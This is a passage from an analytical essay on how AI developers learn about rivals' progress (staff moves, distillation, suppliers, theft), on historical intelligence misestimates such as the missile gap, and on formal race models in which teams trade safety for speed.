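Companies also learn about one another in ways outsiders rarely see, through researchers who change jobs, suppliers who serve several developers, and people who steal information. Many leaks reveal both a rival's progress, such as an internal model's score, and its methods, such as how it trained that model. Information about progress helps a company judge who is ahead, while information about methods helps it catch up.

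The table lists the main channels. Some of the conduct in its last column only breaches a contract, which can lead to a lawsuit but not to prison.

| Channel | What a rival can learn | Usually lawful | Against the law or a contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff who change employer | Internal models' abilities, plans, methods that worked or failed | Hiring them and asking about their experience | Taking files or passing on trade secrets |
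| Shared investors | Revenue, spending plans, release dates | Investing in two competitors | Passing on what one company said in confidence |
| Cloud and chip suppliers | How many chips a developer has, and when it uses them | Keeping records of one's own sales | Copying or inspecting a customer's models without permission |
| Customers with early access | A model's abilities shortly before release | Testing the model for one's own use | Breaking a confidentiality agreement |
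| Journalists' sources | Names, dates and rumoured abilities of internal models | Publishing and reading the report | The source may break an employment contract |
| Distillation | The abilities of a released model | Distilling one's own model, or another with permission | Using fraudulent accounts or breaking the terms of service |
| Theft and intrusion | Anything, up to the model itself | Nothing | All of it |

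### Staff who change employer

A researcher who moves to a rival knows how good their former employer's internal models were when they left, and may know when its next large training run was due to start. This knowledge soon goes out of date, while a good training method stays useful for longer. Departing staff therefore probably do more to help a rival catch up than to show it how far behind it is.

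California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, does not enforce most agreements that stop people from joining a competitor. Companies there rely on trade secret law, which protects valuable information that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. It does not cover a person's general skill and experience.

Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiring away xAI's staff and encouraging them to steal secrets, including source code. Eight xAI employees had left for OpenAI at about the same time. But on 24 February 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit because xAI had not pointed to any misconduct by OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026).

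xAI tried again, arguing that OpenAI wanted to know how it had developed its Grok models. Lin dismissed the new version on 15 June, this time for good. Konduparty (2026) reports that she found no evidence that OpenAI had induced a former xAI engineer to reveal secrets, and that she called questions about past work a routine part of hiring. OpenAI said the engineer had never worked there. In Ars Technica's *Musk has no proof OpenAI stole xAI trade secrets, judge rules*, the litigator Sarah Tishler explains that xAI had to show that OpenAI had received and used its secrets, and that even downloaded files would not be enough.

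The rulings do not prove that OpenAI learned nothing. A company can lawfully learn a lot by interviewing a rival's staff, including people it never hires. A rival that suspects theft will struggle to prove it.

### How fast industrial secrets spread

The best measurement of how fast secrets reach competitors is from 1985, when the economist Edwin Mansfield obtained data from 100 American firms. On average, rivals knew about a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months. Detailed information about how a new product or process worked generally leaked out within about a year.

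If a product takes three years to develop, rivals learn of the project when it is between a third and a half finished, and still have time to respond. AI companies release new models every few months or even weeks. If news of their decisions spread at the speed Mansfield found, a rival would usually hear of a decision to train a model long after it could have bought access to that model.

To see how much the speed matters, suppose that a secret has the same chance of leaking every month and takes 12 months to leak on average. It then has a 15% chance of leaking within two months, which is roughly how long Anthropic had a model as good as Fable 5.2 before releasing one. If AI secrets leak four times as fast, after three months on average, that chance is 49%.

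AI secrets may well spread faster than industrial secrets did in 1985. Many of the people who know them work in one metropolitan area and change jobs easily, and a useful idea may fit in a sentence. But rivals cannot buy an internal model and take it apart, as they often can with a new industrial product. Mansfield's figures are therefore better evidence that companies cannot keep secrets for many years than that they cannot keep them for two months.

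A later study, *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?*, uses citations to measure how quickly ideas spread and finds much longer delays. Science most often took 3.3 years to pass between firms, and technology 4.8 years. These figures don't contradict Mansfield's, because a citation appears only when someone publishes work that builds on an idea, which can be long after they first heard of it.

### Distillation

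Distillation lets a company copy a rival's abilities without knowing how the rival produced them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

In June, Anthropic told US senators that operators linked to Alibaba had run a larger campaign. ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026) gives the figures as 28.8 million exchanges through about 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, no more than a busy customer might make, which helps explain why such campaigns are hard to spot. By September, Anthropic had accused seven Chinese developers and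 attributed 151 million exchanges to a single Alibaba operation, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026).

The accusations rest mainly on Anthropic's own records, though it says other companies sometimes saw the same activity. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, as saying that the whole industry uses distillation and that Anthropic wants to hold back China's progress. Fortune (2026) treats distillation as a grey area close to standard industry practice. Anthropic agrees that the technique is legitimate but objects to competitors using fraudulent accounts and breaking its terms of service.

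Distillation gives a follower access to the leader's public models, but not its internal ones. The leader may learn more about the follower. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, so Anthropic could see which skills MiniMax was trying to improve. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

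Anthropic also says that much of Chinese developers' rapid progress comes from copying American models, and that outsiders wrongly take this progress as evidence that the developers can innovate around American chip controls. Anthropic supports those controls, so it has an interest in this conclusion. If Anthropic is right, the three-month gap between the best Chinese and American models understates how far behind the Chinese developers would be without American models to copy.

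### Suppliers, investors, early customers and the press

A cloud provider knows how many chips a developer rents from it and when those chips are busy, which a satellite image of a data centre does not show. Steady use for weeks may point to a large training run, while use that rises and falls with the working day suggests that the developer is serving customers.

Some providers also compete with their customers. The essay *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that Google, Amazon and Microsoft hold copies of Claude's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, in ordinary data centres. It says Anthropic probably lacks camera feeds or tamper-proof records that would show who has had physical access to the machines. Anthropic has also agreed to a computing partnership with SpaceX, whose chief executive, Musk, also runs a rival AI company.

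This doesn't mean that these providers look at Claude's weights or pass on what they know. If they did, they would lose customers and would probably lose in court. But a customer cannot easily check what a provider's cloud staff tell the colleagues who build its AI models. Chip makers are in a similar position, since they can see from their orders which developers will have more computing power next year.

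Investors see less of a company's technology but more of its plans. They may learn how much it expects to spend and when it hopes to release its next product. Some investors back rival companies, as Microsoft has done by putting money into both OpenAI and Anthropic.

Customers with early access can test a model themselves. Any of the selected users who first had Gemini 4 Carbon could have told a competitor how well it worked on their tasks, but not much about whatever Google was training next.

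Journalists can have sources deeper inside a company, and all its rivals can read a report as soon as it is published. But a rival cannot question an anonymous source, who may have misunderstood the project, hold a grudge or be passing on a rumour that the company wants to spread. Such a report is more useful for learning that a project exists than for estimating how many months ahead it puts the company.

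### Theft and intrusion

The longest-running AI trade secret case concerns Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. In March 2024 prosecutors charged him with stealing trade secrets while secretly working for two Chinese companies (U.S. Department of Justice, *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*). In January 2026 a jury convicted him of taking thousands of pages of confidential information, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft.

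The judge later set aside the espionage counts because he did not find enough evidence that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government (Business Today, 2026). The theft convictions stood, and on 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one year in prison minus a day (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). The files concerned Google's AI supercomputing, and prosecutors said that Ding's own Chinese company planned to copy and improve on Google's computing platform. The files could have helped a follower build a data centre, but were probably much less useful for judging how good Google's next model would be.

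A more recent case may have involved conversations about a company's plans. Around 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recording device behind a television in an executive conference room. Federal authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, on 9 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026), OpenAI determined that someone had installed the device two days before staff found it and its contents were encrypted.

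Officials say the aim was to capture sensitive conversations about OpenAI's technology, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to the single charge of intercepting oral communications. On 24 November a judge allowed his release on a $1 million bond. In a defence motion quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), his lawyers said prosecutors had admitted finding "no new evidence" that he was stealing trade secrets or acting for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that the defence had no grounds to assume the investigation was over. The trial should begin in January 2027, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *交100万美元保释金，戴电子脚镣！OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获释* (2026).

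Also in October, the security start-up Cathedral said that its AI agents had got into Anthropic's business systems in less than 12 hours. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the agents got in through another company's software and reached meeting transcripts, workplace messages, salaries and job offers. Anthropic said that Cathedral had reached only a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, after failing for days to break into Anthropic's own software. AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026) reports that Anthropic also said the intruders did not reach source code or model weights.

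The transcripts and messages might have been enough for a rival that only wanted to know how far ahead Anthropic was. Staff may mention in a meeting how a new model is performing, and job offers show which teams are growing. A company can therefore guard its weights well and still reveal its progress through much less secure software.

Anthropic said its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had found no evidence that anyone else had used the same weaknesses. But the public hears mainly about detected thefts, so these cases don't show how many thefts succeeded.

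### What leaks do to a lead

Leaks can make a leader more certain of its lead while also shortening it. The table applies the worked example to several cases. Each month of slowdown is still worth 1 unit, and being overtaken still loses 60. The changes in the lead are invented.

| What happens | Best guess of the lead | Standard deviation | Best slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing leaks | 6 months | 3 months | none |
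| Only the leader learns about its rival | 6 months | 1 month | about 3.5 months |
| Both learn, and the rival gains two months | 4 months | 1 month | about 1.5 months |
| Both learn, and the rival gains four months | 2 months | 1 month | none |
| Tighter security adds two months to the lead | 8 months | 3 months | about 1.9 months |

Leaks in both directions can thus make a slowdown easier, as long as the leader still has a lead of more than about two and a half months. Tighter security can also make a slowdown easier by lengthening the lead. But if rivals tighten their security too, the leader knows less about them, and the rivals have to guess how far behind they are.

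An undetected theft is worse for the leader than an ordinary leak. Someone who steals a model's weights can test the model, use it for research and train it further. The thief knows that the lead has gone, but the leader thinks it is still ahead. In the worked example, even a leader whose estimate of its lead has a standard deviation of only one month should not slow down if it sees more than about a 5% chance that a rival has secretly stolen its best model. Good security therefore helps a leader to slow down, because it makes such a theft easier to rule out.

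A company would ideally protect its methods but let others see its progress. New employees and stolen files rarely separate the two so neatly.

### What intelligence services add

Governments can recruit insiders and intercept communications abroad, which companies aren't allowed to do. An American intelligence service might therefore be able to tell how advanced China's internal models are, which is the part of the race American companies know least about. Very little is publicly known about whether any service has done this or how accurate its estimates are.

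A company also would not necessarily receive what intelligence agencies learn about its rivals. In 2014 President Obama barred American intelligence agencies from collecting foreign trade secrets to give American companies a competitive advantage, though they could still collect them to protect national security. Under that rule, an agency could estimate China's progress for the president but could not gather Chinese training methods for OpenAI's benefit.

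More is public about what American officials suspect other governments of doing. They have long warned that China is increasing its efforts to obtain American intellectual property, according to Axios' *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets for China* (2026). The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees And A Saudi National Charged* describes a case unrelated to AI, in which prosecutors accused Twitter insiders of giving the Saudi government users' private information. As the Ding case shows, a government's involvement can be hard to prove even when the theft is clear.

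According to Tangermann, an unnamed Trump administration official told the Washington Post after the Cathedral intrusion that if a new start-up could get in, "potentially, the Chinese aren't far behind". Anthropic's security standard for its more dangerous models was at one time meant to stop corporate spies, but did not cover insiders working for a government. A leading American developer should therefore allow for the possibility that China knows more about the developer's internal models than the developer knows about China's.

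## Whether leaders tend to overestimate their rivals

In the worked example, the leader's estimate of its lead was uncertain but right on average. People who doubt that a race is necessary often argue that leaders underestimate their lead because they fear their rivals. If that is true, a leader can slow down for longer than it thinks.

The usual evidence that leaders overestimate their rivals is three American mistakes, about a German atomic bomb, Soviet bombers and Soviet missiles. But American intelligence has also greatly underestimated rivals.

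### The German bomb

Scientists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. Many people feared that Germany might have as much as a two-year lead in developing a bomb, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History.

American fears of a German atomic bomb were reasonable at first. The Department of Energy's *Atomic Rivals and the ALSOS Mission* describes a German programme that began in April 1939 and was doing experiments comparable to the American ones by October 1940. Then a German physicist's miscalculation led his colleagues to rule out graphite, which the Americans later used in the first working reactor. American scientists had recently begun keeping their results secret, so the Germans could not discover the error by reading them. By mid-1941 German researchers were pessimistic about building any nuclear weapon, and a year later Germany decided against a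 large programme.

The Allies knew almost none of this. They knew Germany had uranium and was interested in Norwegian heavy water, which is useful in some reactors. In 1943 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr escaped with a drawing of a German reactor, but nobody at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, was sure how to interpret it.

After the Allies landed in France in June 1944, an intelligence team called the Alsos mission followed the armies to look for signs of German atomic research. In late November it found strong evidence at the University of Strasbourg that the Germans had not got beyond research and development. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*, the mission's scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded that Germany had no bomb and was "not likely to have one in a reasonable time". The remaining fears of a German bomb ended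 in April 1945, when the Allies captured most of Germany's uranium. At the surrender in May, German physicists were still trying to start a chain reaction, something the Americans had done 29 months earlier.

The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the American project because he feared a German bomb. In his account of leaving Los Alamos, he says he began to doubt the danger before the end of 1944, reasoning that if the Americans were taking so long, the Germans were unlikely to be first. Once it was evident that Germany had abandoned its project, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

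Haydn Belfield's *Are you really in a race?* (2022) describes Rotblat as the only scientist to resign for this reason. Rotblat recalls that some colleagues stayed to see whether the bomb would work. Others hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, or feared for their careers. Security officials insisted that he keep his reason for leaving secret, so he could not try to persuade anyone else.

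### Bombers and missiles

Between 1954 and 1957, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had, or would soon have, hundreds of long-range bombers. Belfield writes that the United States expanded its own fleet to more than 2,500 in the same period. But in 1956 the Soviet Union had only 30 M-4s, the jet bombers at the centre of the alarm, and it built only 93 in all. According to Gresham, American U-2 spy planes began flying deep into Soviet territory in July 1956 and showed within weeks that the "bomber gap" was a myth.

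The "missile gap" lasted longer. In August 1957 the Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American analysts had to guess how quickly the Soviets would build more missiles. The *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) give the forecasts American agencies made in 1960.

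| Forecast made in 1960 | Soviet ICBMs by mid-1961 | Soviet ICBMs by mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |
| CIA | 150 | 400 |
| Air Force | 200 | 700 |

In September 1961 the intelligence agencies made a "sharp downward revision" in their estimate of Soviet launchers, to between 10 and 25 (*Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, 1961, later published by the State Department). By that count, the CIA's forecast had been 6 to 15 times too high, and even the Army and Navy had expected at least twice as many missiles as there were.

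Daniel Ellsberg's well-known figure of four missiles is lower still. Belfield links it to an estimate of June 1961, but that month's estimate was 50 to 100 launchers, according to another State Department document. If Ellsberg was right, even the September range was too high.

The Americans had earlier overestimated Soviet missiles, but the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* explains that their forecasts in the 1960s failed to allow for how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed American missile numbers.

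### The Soviet bomb

The United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945 and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949, so the American lead lasted about four years. American analysts had expected it to last about eight. Steury (2005) notes in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* that their forecasts became less accurate as they became more precise. In October 1946 they expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 they considered mid-1953 the most probable date, and they repeated that estimate five days before the Soviet test.

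Even the analysts' worst case put the first Soviet bomb too late. In June 1947 they assumed that the Soviet Union had a small experimental reactor, like the American one of December 1942, and would now progress as fast as the Americans had, so they called January 1950 the earliest possible date for a bomb. But Soviet scientists had help that the Americans had lacked, including spies inside the American project, captured German experts, published American research and the knowledge that a bomb could work.

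The analysts relied too heavily on estimates of the Soviet uranium supply. They thought the Soviet Union had very little usable ore, and they trusted this estimate because it came from geological surveys, although the surveys dated from before the war. A chemical plant in eastern Germany provided better evidence. It was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, when the whole United States produced 3 to 5 tons of calcium a year. Calcium that pure was useful for making uranium metal, and the shipments were enough to make as much as 60 tons of the metal a month. The analysts noticed that this did not fit their ore estimate, but they did not revise it.

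People with more secret information often made worse predictions. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, knew that he controlled 97% of the world's known uranium. In November 1945 he told the Senate that the Soviet Union would probably need 15 to 20 years to build a bomb if it worked in complete secrecy. The physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz publicly predicted in 1946 that other countries could build one in about five years. Gordin writes in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that Groves correctly expected a uranium shortage and a ruined economy to slow the Soviet project, but underestimated how ruthlessly Stalin would drive the country to overcome them.

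### The DeepSeek surprise

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through problems step by step before answering. It performed about as well on many tests as OpenAI's o1, which OpenAI had released as a preview four months earlier. A week later, shares in the American chip designer Nvidia fell 17% in a day, reducing its market value by almost $600 billion.

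The fall in Nvidia's shares indicates only that investors had not expected a Chinese company with limited access to American chips to do so well so cheaply. American developers could have anticipated R1, because DeepSeek had released a preview of its reasoning model in November and the underlying model, V3, in December. Amodei argued in January that DeepSeek's costs were roughly in line with the industry's usual rate of improvement. The episode is therefore good evidence that outsiders underestimated a Chinese rival, but much weaker evidence that the leading companies did.

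### Why estimates are too high

Planners often prepare for the worst case because being caught unprepared would do so much harm. This is sensible when choosing what to do, but as people repeat the worst case, they can easily start to treat it as a forecast. In the late 1950s American officials expected several hundred Soviet missiles by 1960 or 1961, or by 1959 if the Soviet Union made an all-out effort, which it did not. AI developers make the same mistake if they start by assuming that a rival's best model might be as good as their own and end up believing that it is.

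Organisations can also gain from a frightening rival. The Air Force, which operated America's bombers and most of its long-range missiles, gave the highest forecasts of Soviet missiles. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. Gordin finds the same division over when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb. The Air Force expected it soon, while the Navy, perhaps afraid of becoming obsolete, expected it later.

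An AI company that wants government support or tighter controls on chip exports benefits if officials think China is close behind, but when it raises money, it benefits if investors think its lead is large. Rendall and colleagues note that much of the American lobbying about a race with China comes from the technology industry. They compare this lobbying to past cases in which groups with inside information and an interest in competition exaggerated foreign threats.

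Rivals may also boast. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed to be turning out missiles "like sausages" when he had hardly any. In AI, a company can exaggerate much more freely about an internal model than about a released one, which anyone can test. But some boasts have substance, and ignoring them can also be a mistake. In November 1947 the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, hinted that his country already knew the secret of the bomb. It did not test one for almost two years, but it was much closer than American analysts believed.

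Finally, analysts tend to assume a rival will do what they would do. The CIA's *Intelligence Aspects of the "Missile Gap"* (1968) attributes the public alarm partly to comparisons between what the Soviet Union might build and what the United States planned to build. Analysts had also assumed that the Soviet Union was steadily deploying its first type of ICBM.

An AI company could easily overestimate a rival by assuming that the rival's progress is speeding up as much as its own. In October 2026 Anthropic's progress was speeding up and, by Google's account, Google's was not. If Anthropic had assumed that Google's was speeding up just as much, it would have overestimated Google's internal models.

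### Why estimates are too low

Assuming that a rival resembles oneself can also lead to underestimating that rival. In 1947 American analysts based their estimate of the Soviet timetable on their own project and did not allow for the advantages of going second. Rotblat reasoned in much the same way about Germany and was right, because Germany was not copying a finished bomb. An AI company that spent a year developing a training method should not expect a rival to need a year if the rival can hire the company's staff or distil its models.

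Secrecy makes a rival's progress easy to miss. By March 1948, CIA officers abroad were reporting that no useful scientific information was coming out of the Soviet Union. The Allies could eventually send investigators into Germany, but *Book Review Roundtable Nuclear Spies* points out that this was impossible in the Soviet Union. Without evidence, some people imagine a great deal of progress and others assume there is none, so secrecy makes errors larger but doesn't always push them in one direction. Models that AI companies keep internal have the same effect on their rivals' estimates.

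Contempt more clearly leads leaders to underestimate their rivals. Groves publicly justified his long estimates by citing his poor opinion of Soviet engineers and scientists. President Truman thought the Soviet Union would "never" match the American achievement, according to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*. American developers risk a milder version of this mistake if they dismiss Chinese companies as copyists. Even if those companies do copy, that is a poor reason to expect them to be slow, because copying helped the Soviet Union build an atomic bomb four years after the United States did.

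Underestimates in AI probably come most often from relying on things that are easy to count. Chips today are like uranium ore in the 1940s. A shortage of them slows a developer down, but a count of chips leaves out better training methods, as the mistaken guesses about Claude's training showed. A tested model is more like the calcium shipments, because it is evidence of what the rival has managed to do with its resources.

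### Misjudging a rival and misjudging the whole field

A leader can also be wrong about how quickly everyone is advancing. By 1941 German physicists had become too pessimistic about whether anyone could build a nuclear weapon in time to affect the war. They were mainly wrong about the technology, whereas the missile gap was a mistake about a particular rival. American engineers knew how to build missiles but not how many the Soviet Union would choose to build. The DeepSeek surprise involved both kinds of mistake, because some investors had underestimated China and others had underestimated how cheap it was becoming for anyone to build a good model.

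Most evidence on AI forecasts concerns the whole field. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

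Forecasters had done better the year before. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median forecast with the results on several benchmarks. On FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, the forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. But the forecasts were too low on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, where models scored 72.6% against a forecast of 60%, and on the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench, where the gap was 20 percentage points.

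None of these forecasts shows whether leaders overestimate their rivals. If a leader and its rival both advance faster than expected, the leader may still have judged its lead correctly. But both will reach dangerous capabilities sooner, which leaves the leader less time to decide whether to slow down.

A leader that misjudges the pace of the field can also misjudge a rival if its information about that rival is old. Suppose the leader's best internal model scores 186 on a capability index today, and the leader knows that its rival's best model scored 179 three months ago. If the rival gains 14 points a year, it needs six months to gain those 7 points and has already had three, so the lead is three months. If it gains 28 points a year, it needed only three months and has already caught up. A leader that underestimates the pace of the field will therefore tend to overestimate its lead.

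By Todd's scoring, officials who rely on outside forecasts are more likely to underestimate a rival than company leaders are, since the leaders expected slightly too much progress. A government and a company could therefore be biased in opposite directions about the same rival.

### What a biased estimate costs

In the worked example, a leader that correctly believes it is 6 months ahead, with a standard deviation of 1 month, should slow down for about 3.5 months. If it overestimates its rival and believes it is only 3 months ahead, it will slow down for about half a month. The next table compares this with the opposite mistake. Each month of slowdown again adds 1 unit, and being overtaken subtracts 60.

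| Leader's best guess | What an unbiased guess would be | Slowdown it chooses | Chance of being overtaken | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 months | 3.5 months | 0.6% | 3.1 |
| 3 months | 6 months | 0.5 months | almost none | 0.5 |
| 3 months | 3 months | 0.5 months | 0.6% | 0.1 |
| 6 months | 3 months | 3.5 months | 68% | −37.6 |

A leader that overestimates its rival loses about 2.6 units, which is most of the benefit of slowing down, while one that underestimates its rival loses almost 38. A leader that cannot tell which mistake it is making should therefore worry more about underestimating, at least if being overtaken is as harmful as the example assumes.

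This also shows that evidence of bias has to be strong to justify a much longer slowdown. Suppose a leader's analysts put its lead at 3 months, but the leader suspects that they overestimate the rival and that an unbiased estimate would be 6 months. If it puts the chance of this bias at 50%, the best slowdown rises only from 0.5 to 0.8 months. At 90%, the best slowdown is about 1.7 months, and it comes close to 3.5 months only when the leader is almost certain of the bias.

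The calculation leaves out the harm an overestimate can do by provoking the rival. Belfield argues that the missile gap brought the American build-up of ICBMs forward by perhaps five years and intensified the arms race. If a leader's fear also makes its rivals speed up, overestimating them does more harm than the table shows.

### How far the cases support a general rule

Of the six cases here, three are overestimates (the German bomb, Soviet bombers and Soviet missiles in the 1950s) and three are underestimates (the Soviet bomb, Soviet missiles in the 1960s and DeepSeek). A different choice of cases could easily change the count. For example, including the Soviet Union's mistaken belief that the United States would cheat on the ban on biological weapons would add an overestimate, though not one by a leader.

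Accurate estimates should count too, but they are rarely memorable. In 1964, for example, the United States correctly announced that China was about to test its first atomic bomb. Six cases are also too few for an uneven count to mean much. If overestimates and underestimates were equally likely, at least five of the six would fall on the same side about 22% of the time. Nor are the cases independent, since most involve American intelligence and the Soviet Union within a period of about twenty years.

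Belfield does not claim that leaders generally overestimate their rivals. When a reader objected that his essay discussed the overestimates at length and the underestimates only briefly, he agreed that it would be inadequate evidence of an overall pattern. He had meant it as a cautionary tale, to make people check whether they are really in a race.

An estimate can be wrong without being biased. An unbiased forecaster who repeatedly gives a 20% chance of a close rival should find no close rival about four times out of five. The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* calls the forecasts of Soviet missiles "reasonable, although erroneous", and Belfield accepts that the scientists who feared a German bomb were arguably right to act on what they knew. To show bias, a researcher would need many probabilistic forecasts, including those that turned out well.

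AI companies could supply better evidence than the Cold War does. OpenAI and Anthropic have published some figures on internal models that were secret during training. Each could compare the other's figures with what its staff believed at the time. Until they do, the historical cases give a leader good reason to look for evidence that its rivals are further behind than it fears, but not to assume that they are.

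## Whether knowing a rival's progress makes a race safer: the formal models

In the worked example, a leader that learned more about its rival could slow down for longer. But the example held the rival's behaviour fixed. Disclosure often informs both sides, and a rival that learns it is only just behind may take more risks.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, use a formal model to show that a disaster can become more likely when competitors know how far each of them has come. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, extend the model and find that this knowledge makes a disaster less likely unless a small advantage almost settles the race.

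### A race in which teams trade safety for speed

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, which reflects its talent, money and other resources. It chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow it down, so

score = capability − safety level

The team with the highest score builds the AI first. That team's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster. The other teams' safety levels don't affect this risk.

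A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. When *e*, the enmity between teams, is 0, a team does not care who wins, and when it is 1, a team considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *µ*, with every value equally likely. Dropping all precautions adds 1 point to a team's score, so *µ* measures how much capability matters compared with carelessness. If *µ* is 2, the strongest possible team can take every precaution and still beat the weakest possible team taking none.

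The teams choose their safety levels once, at the same time. The model assumes they reach a Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own level.

### When both teams know the gap

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and one is ahead by *Δ*. The leader wants to take as many precautions as it can without losing first place.

If the leader chooses a safety level of *s*, the runner-up can overtake it only by choosing a level just below *s* − *Δ*. The runner-up would then win, and its average result would be about *s* − *Δ*. If it lets the leader win, its average result is (1 − *e*) × *s*. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile if

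*s* − *Δ* > (1 − *e*) × *s*, which means *s* > *Δ* ÷ *e*

The highest safety level the leader can choose without provoking the runner-up is its lead divided by the enmity (*Δ* ÷ *e*), capped at 1. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.6, the leader chooses 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If its lead is at least as large as the enmity, it can be completely safe.

When enmity is 1, the leader's safety level equals its lead, just as a leader that is certain of being six months ahead can stop for almost six months. When enmity is lower, its safety level can exceed its lead, because the runner-up would rather lose to a careful team than win with a dangerous system.

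To find the average risk, one has to weight each gap by how often it occurs. Small gaps are more common than large ones, and the probability density of a gap *Δ* between two teams is 2(*µ* − *Δ*) ÷ *µ*². Multiplying this by the risk at each gap, 1 − *Δ* ÷ *e*, and adding up all gaps from 0 to *e* gives

average risk = *e* ÷ *µ* − *e*² ÷ (3*µ*²)

This holds if *µ* is at least as large as *e*. Otherwise no gap is wide enough for complete safety, and the average risk is 1 − *µ* ÷ (3*e*).

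### When teams know less

A team that knows only its own capability, *x*, cannot tell how close its rival is. Cutting its precautions slightly makes it a little more likely to win, but also makes its AI more dangerous in the cases where it would have won anyway. A strong team has less reason to cut because it will probably win anyway. In equilibrium, each team chooses a safety level of *x* ÷ (1 + *e*), up to a maximum of 1. The average risk is (1 + *e*)² ÷ (3*µ*²) if *µ* is at least 1 + *e*, and 1 − 2*µ* ÷ (3 + 3*e*) if *µ* is smaller.

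If the teams do not know even their own capabilities, they all choose the same safety level *s*, and each of two teams wins half the time. Lowering *s* by a small amount reduces a team's expected payoff by half that amount, because the team would have won half the time anyway. It also raises the team's chance of winning by that amount divided by *µ*, and each extra win is worth *s* × *e*. The loss and gain are equal when *s* is *µ* ÷ (2*e*), so there is no risk if *µ* is at least twice the enmity.

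Armstrong and colleagues thought this last case was close to the AI research of 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard it would be to build AI. A company in 2026 can test its own internal models, so if its rivals disclose nothing, it is closer to the team that knows only its own capability. The effect of disclosure is therefore the difference between the last two columns of the table.

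| Settings for two teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, *µ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, *µ* = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Enmity 0.5, *µ* = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

### Why knowing more can raise the risk

For the first row, one example is a race between teams with capabilities of 1.8 and 1.7. If each team knows only its own capability, the stronger one assumes it is probably well ahead and chooses a safety level of 0.9, which leaves a 10% chance of disaster. If both teams know both numbers, the leader knows its lead is small and chooses a safety level of only 0.1, which raises the chance of disaster to 90%.

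Now suppose the capabilities are 1.2 and 0.2. Without disclosure, the stronger team does not know how weak its rival is and accepts a 40% risk. With disclosure, it knows it can take every precaution and still win, so there is no risk.

With these settings, disclosure lowers the risk whenever the leader is more than twice as capable as its rival, which happens in half of all races. The risk falls by an average of 17 percentage points in those races but rises by 33 points in the other half, so disclosure raises the average risk across all races.

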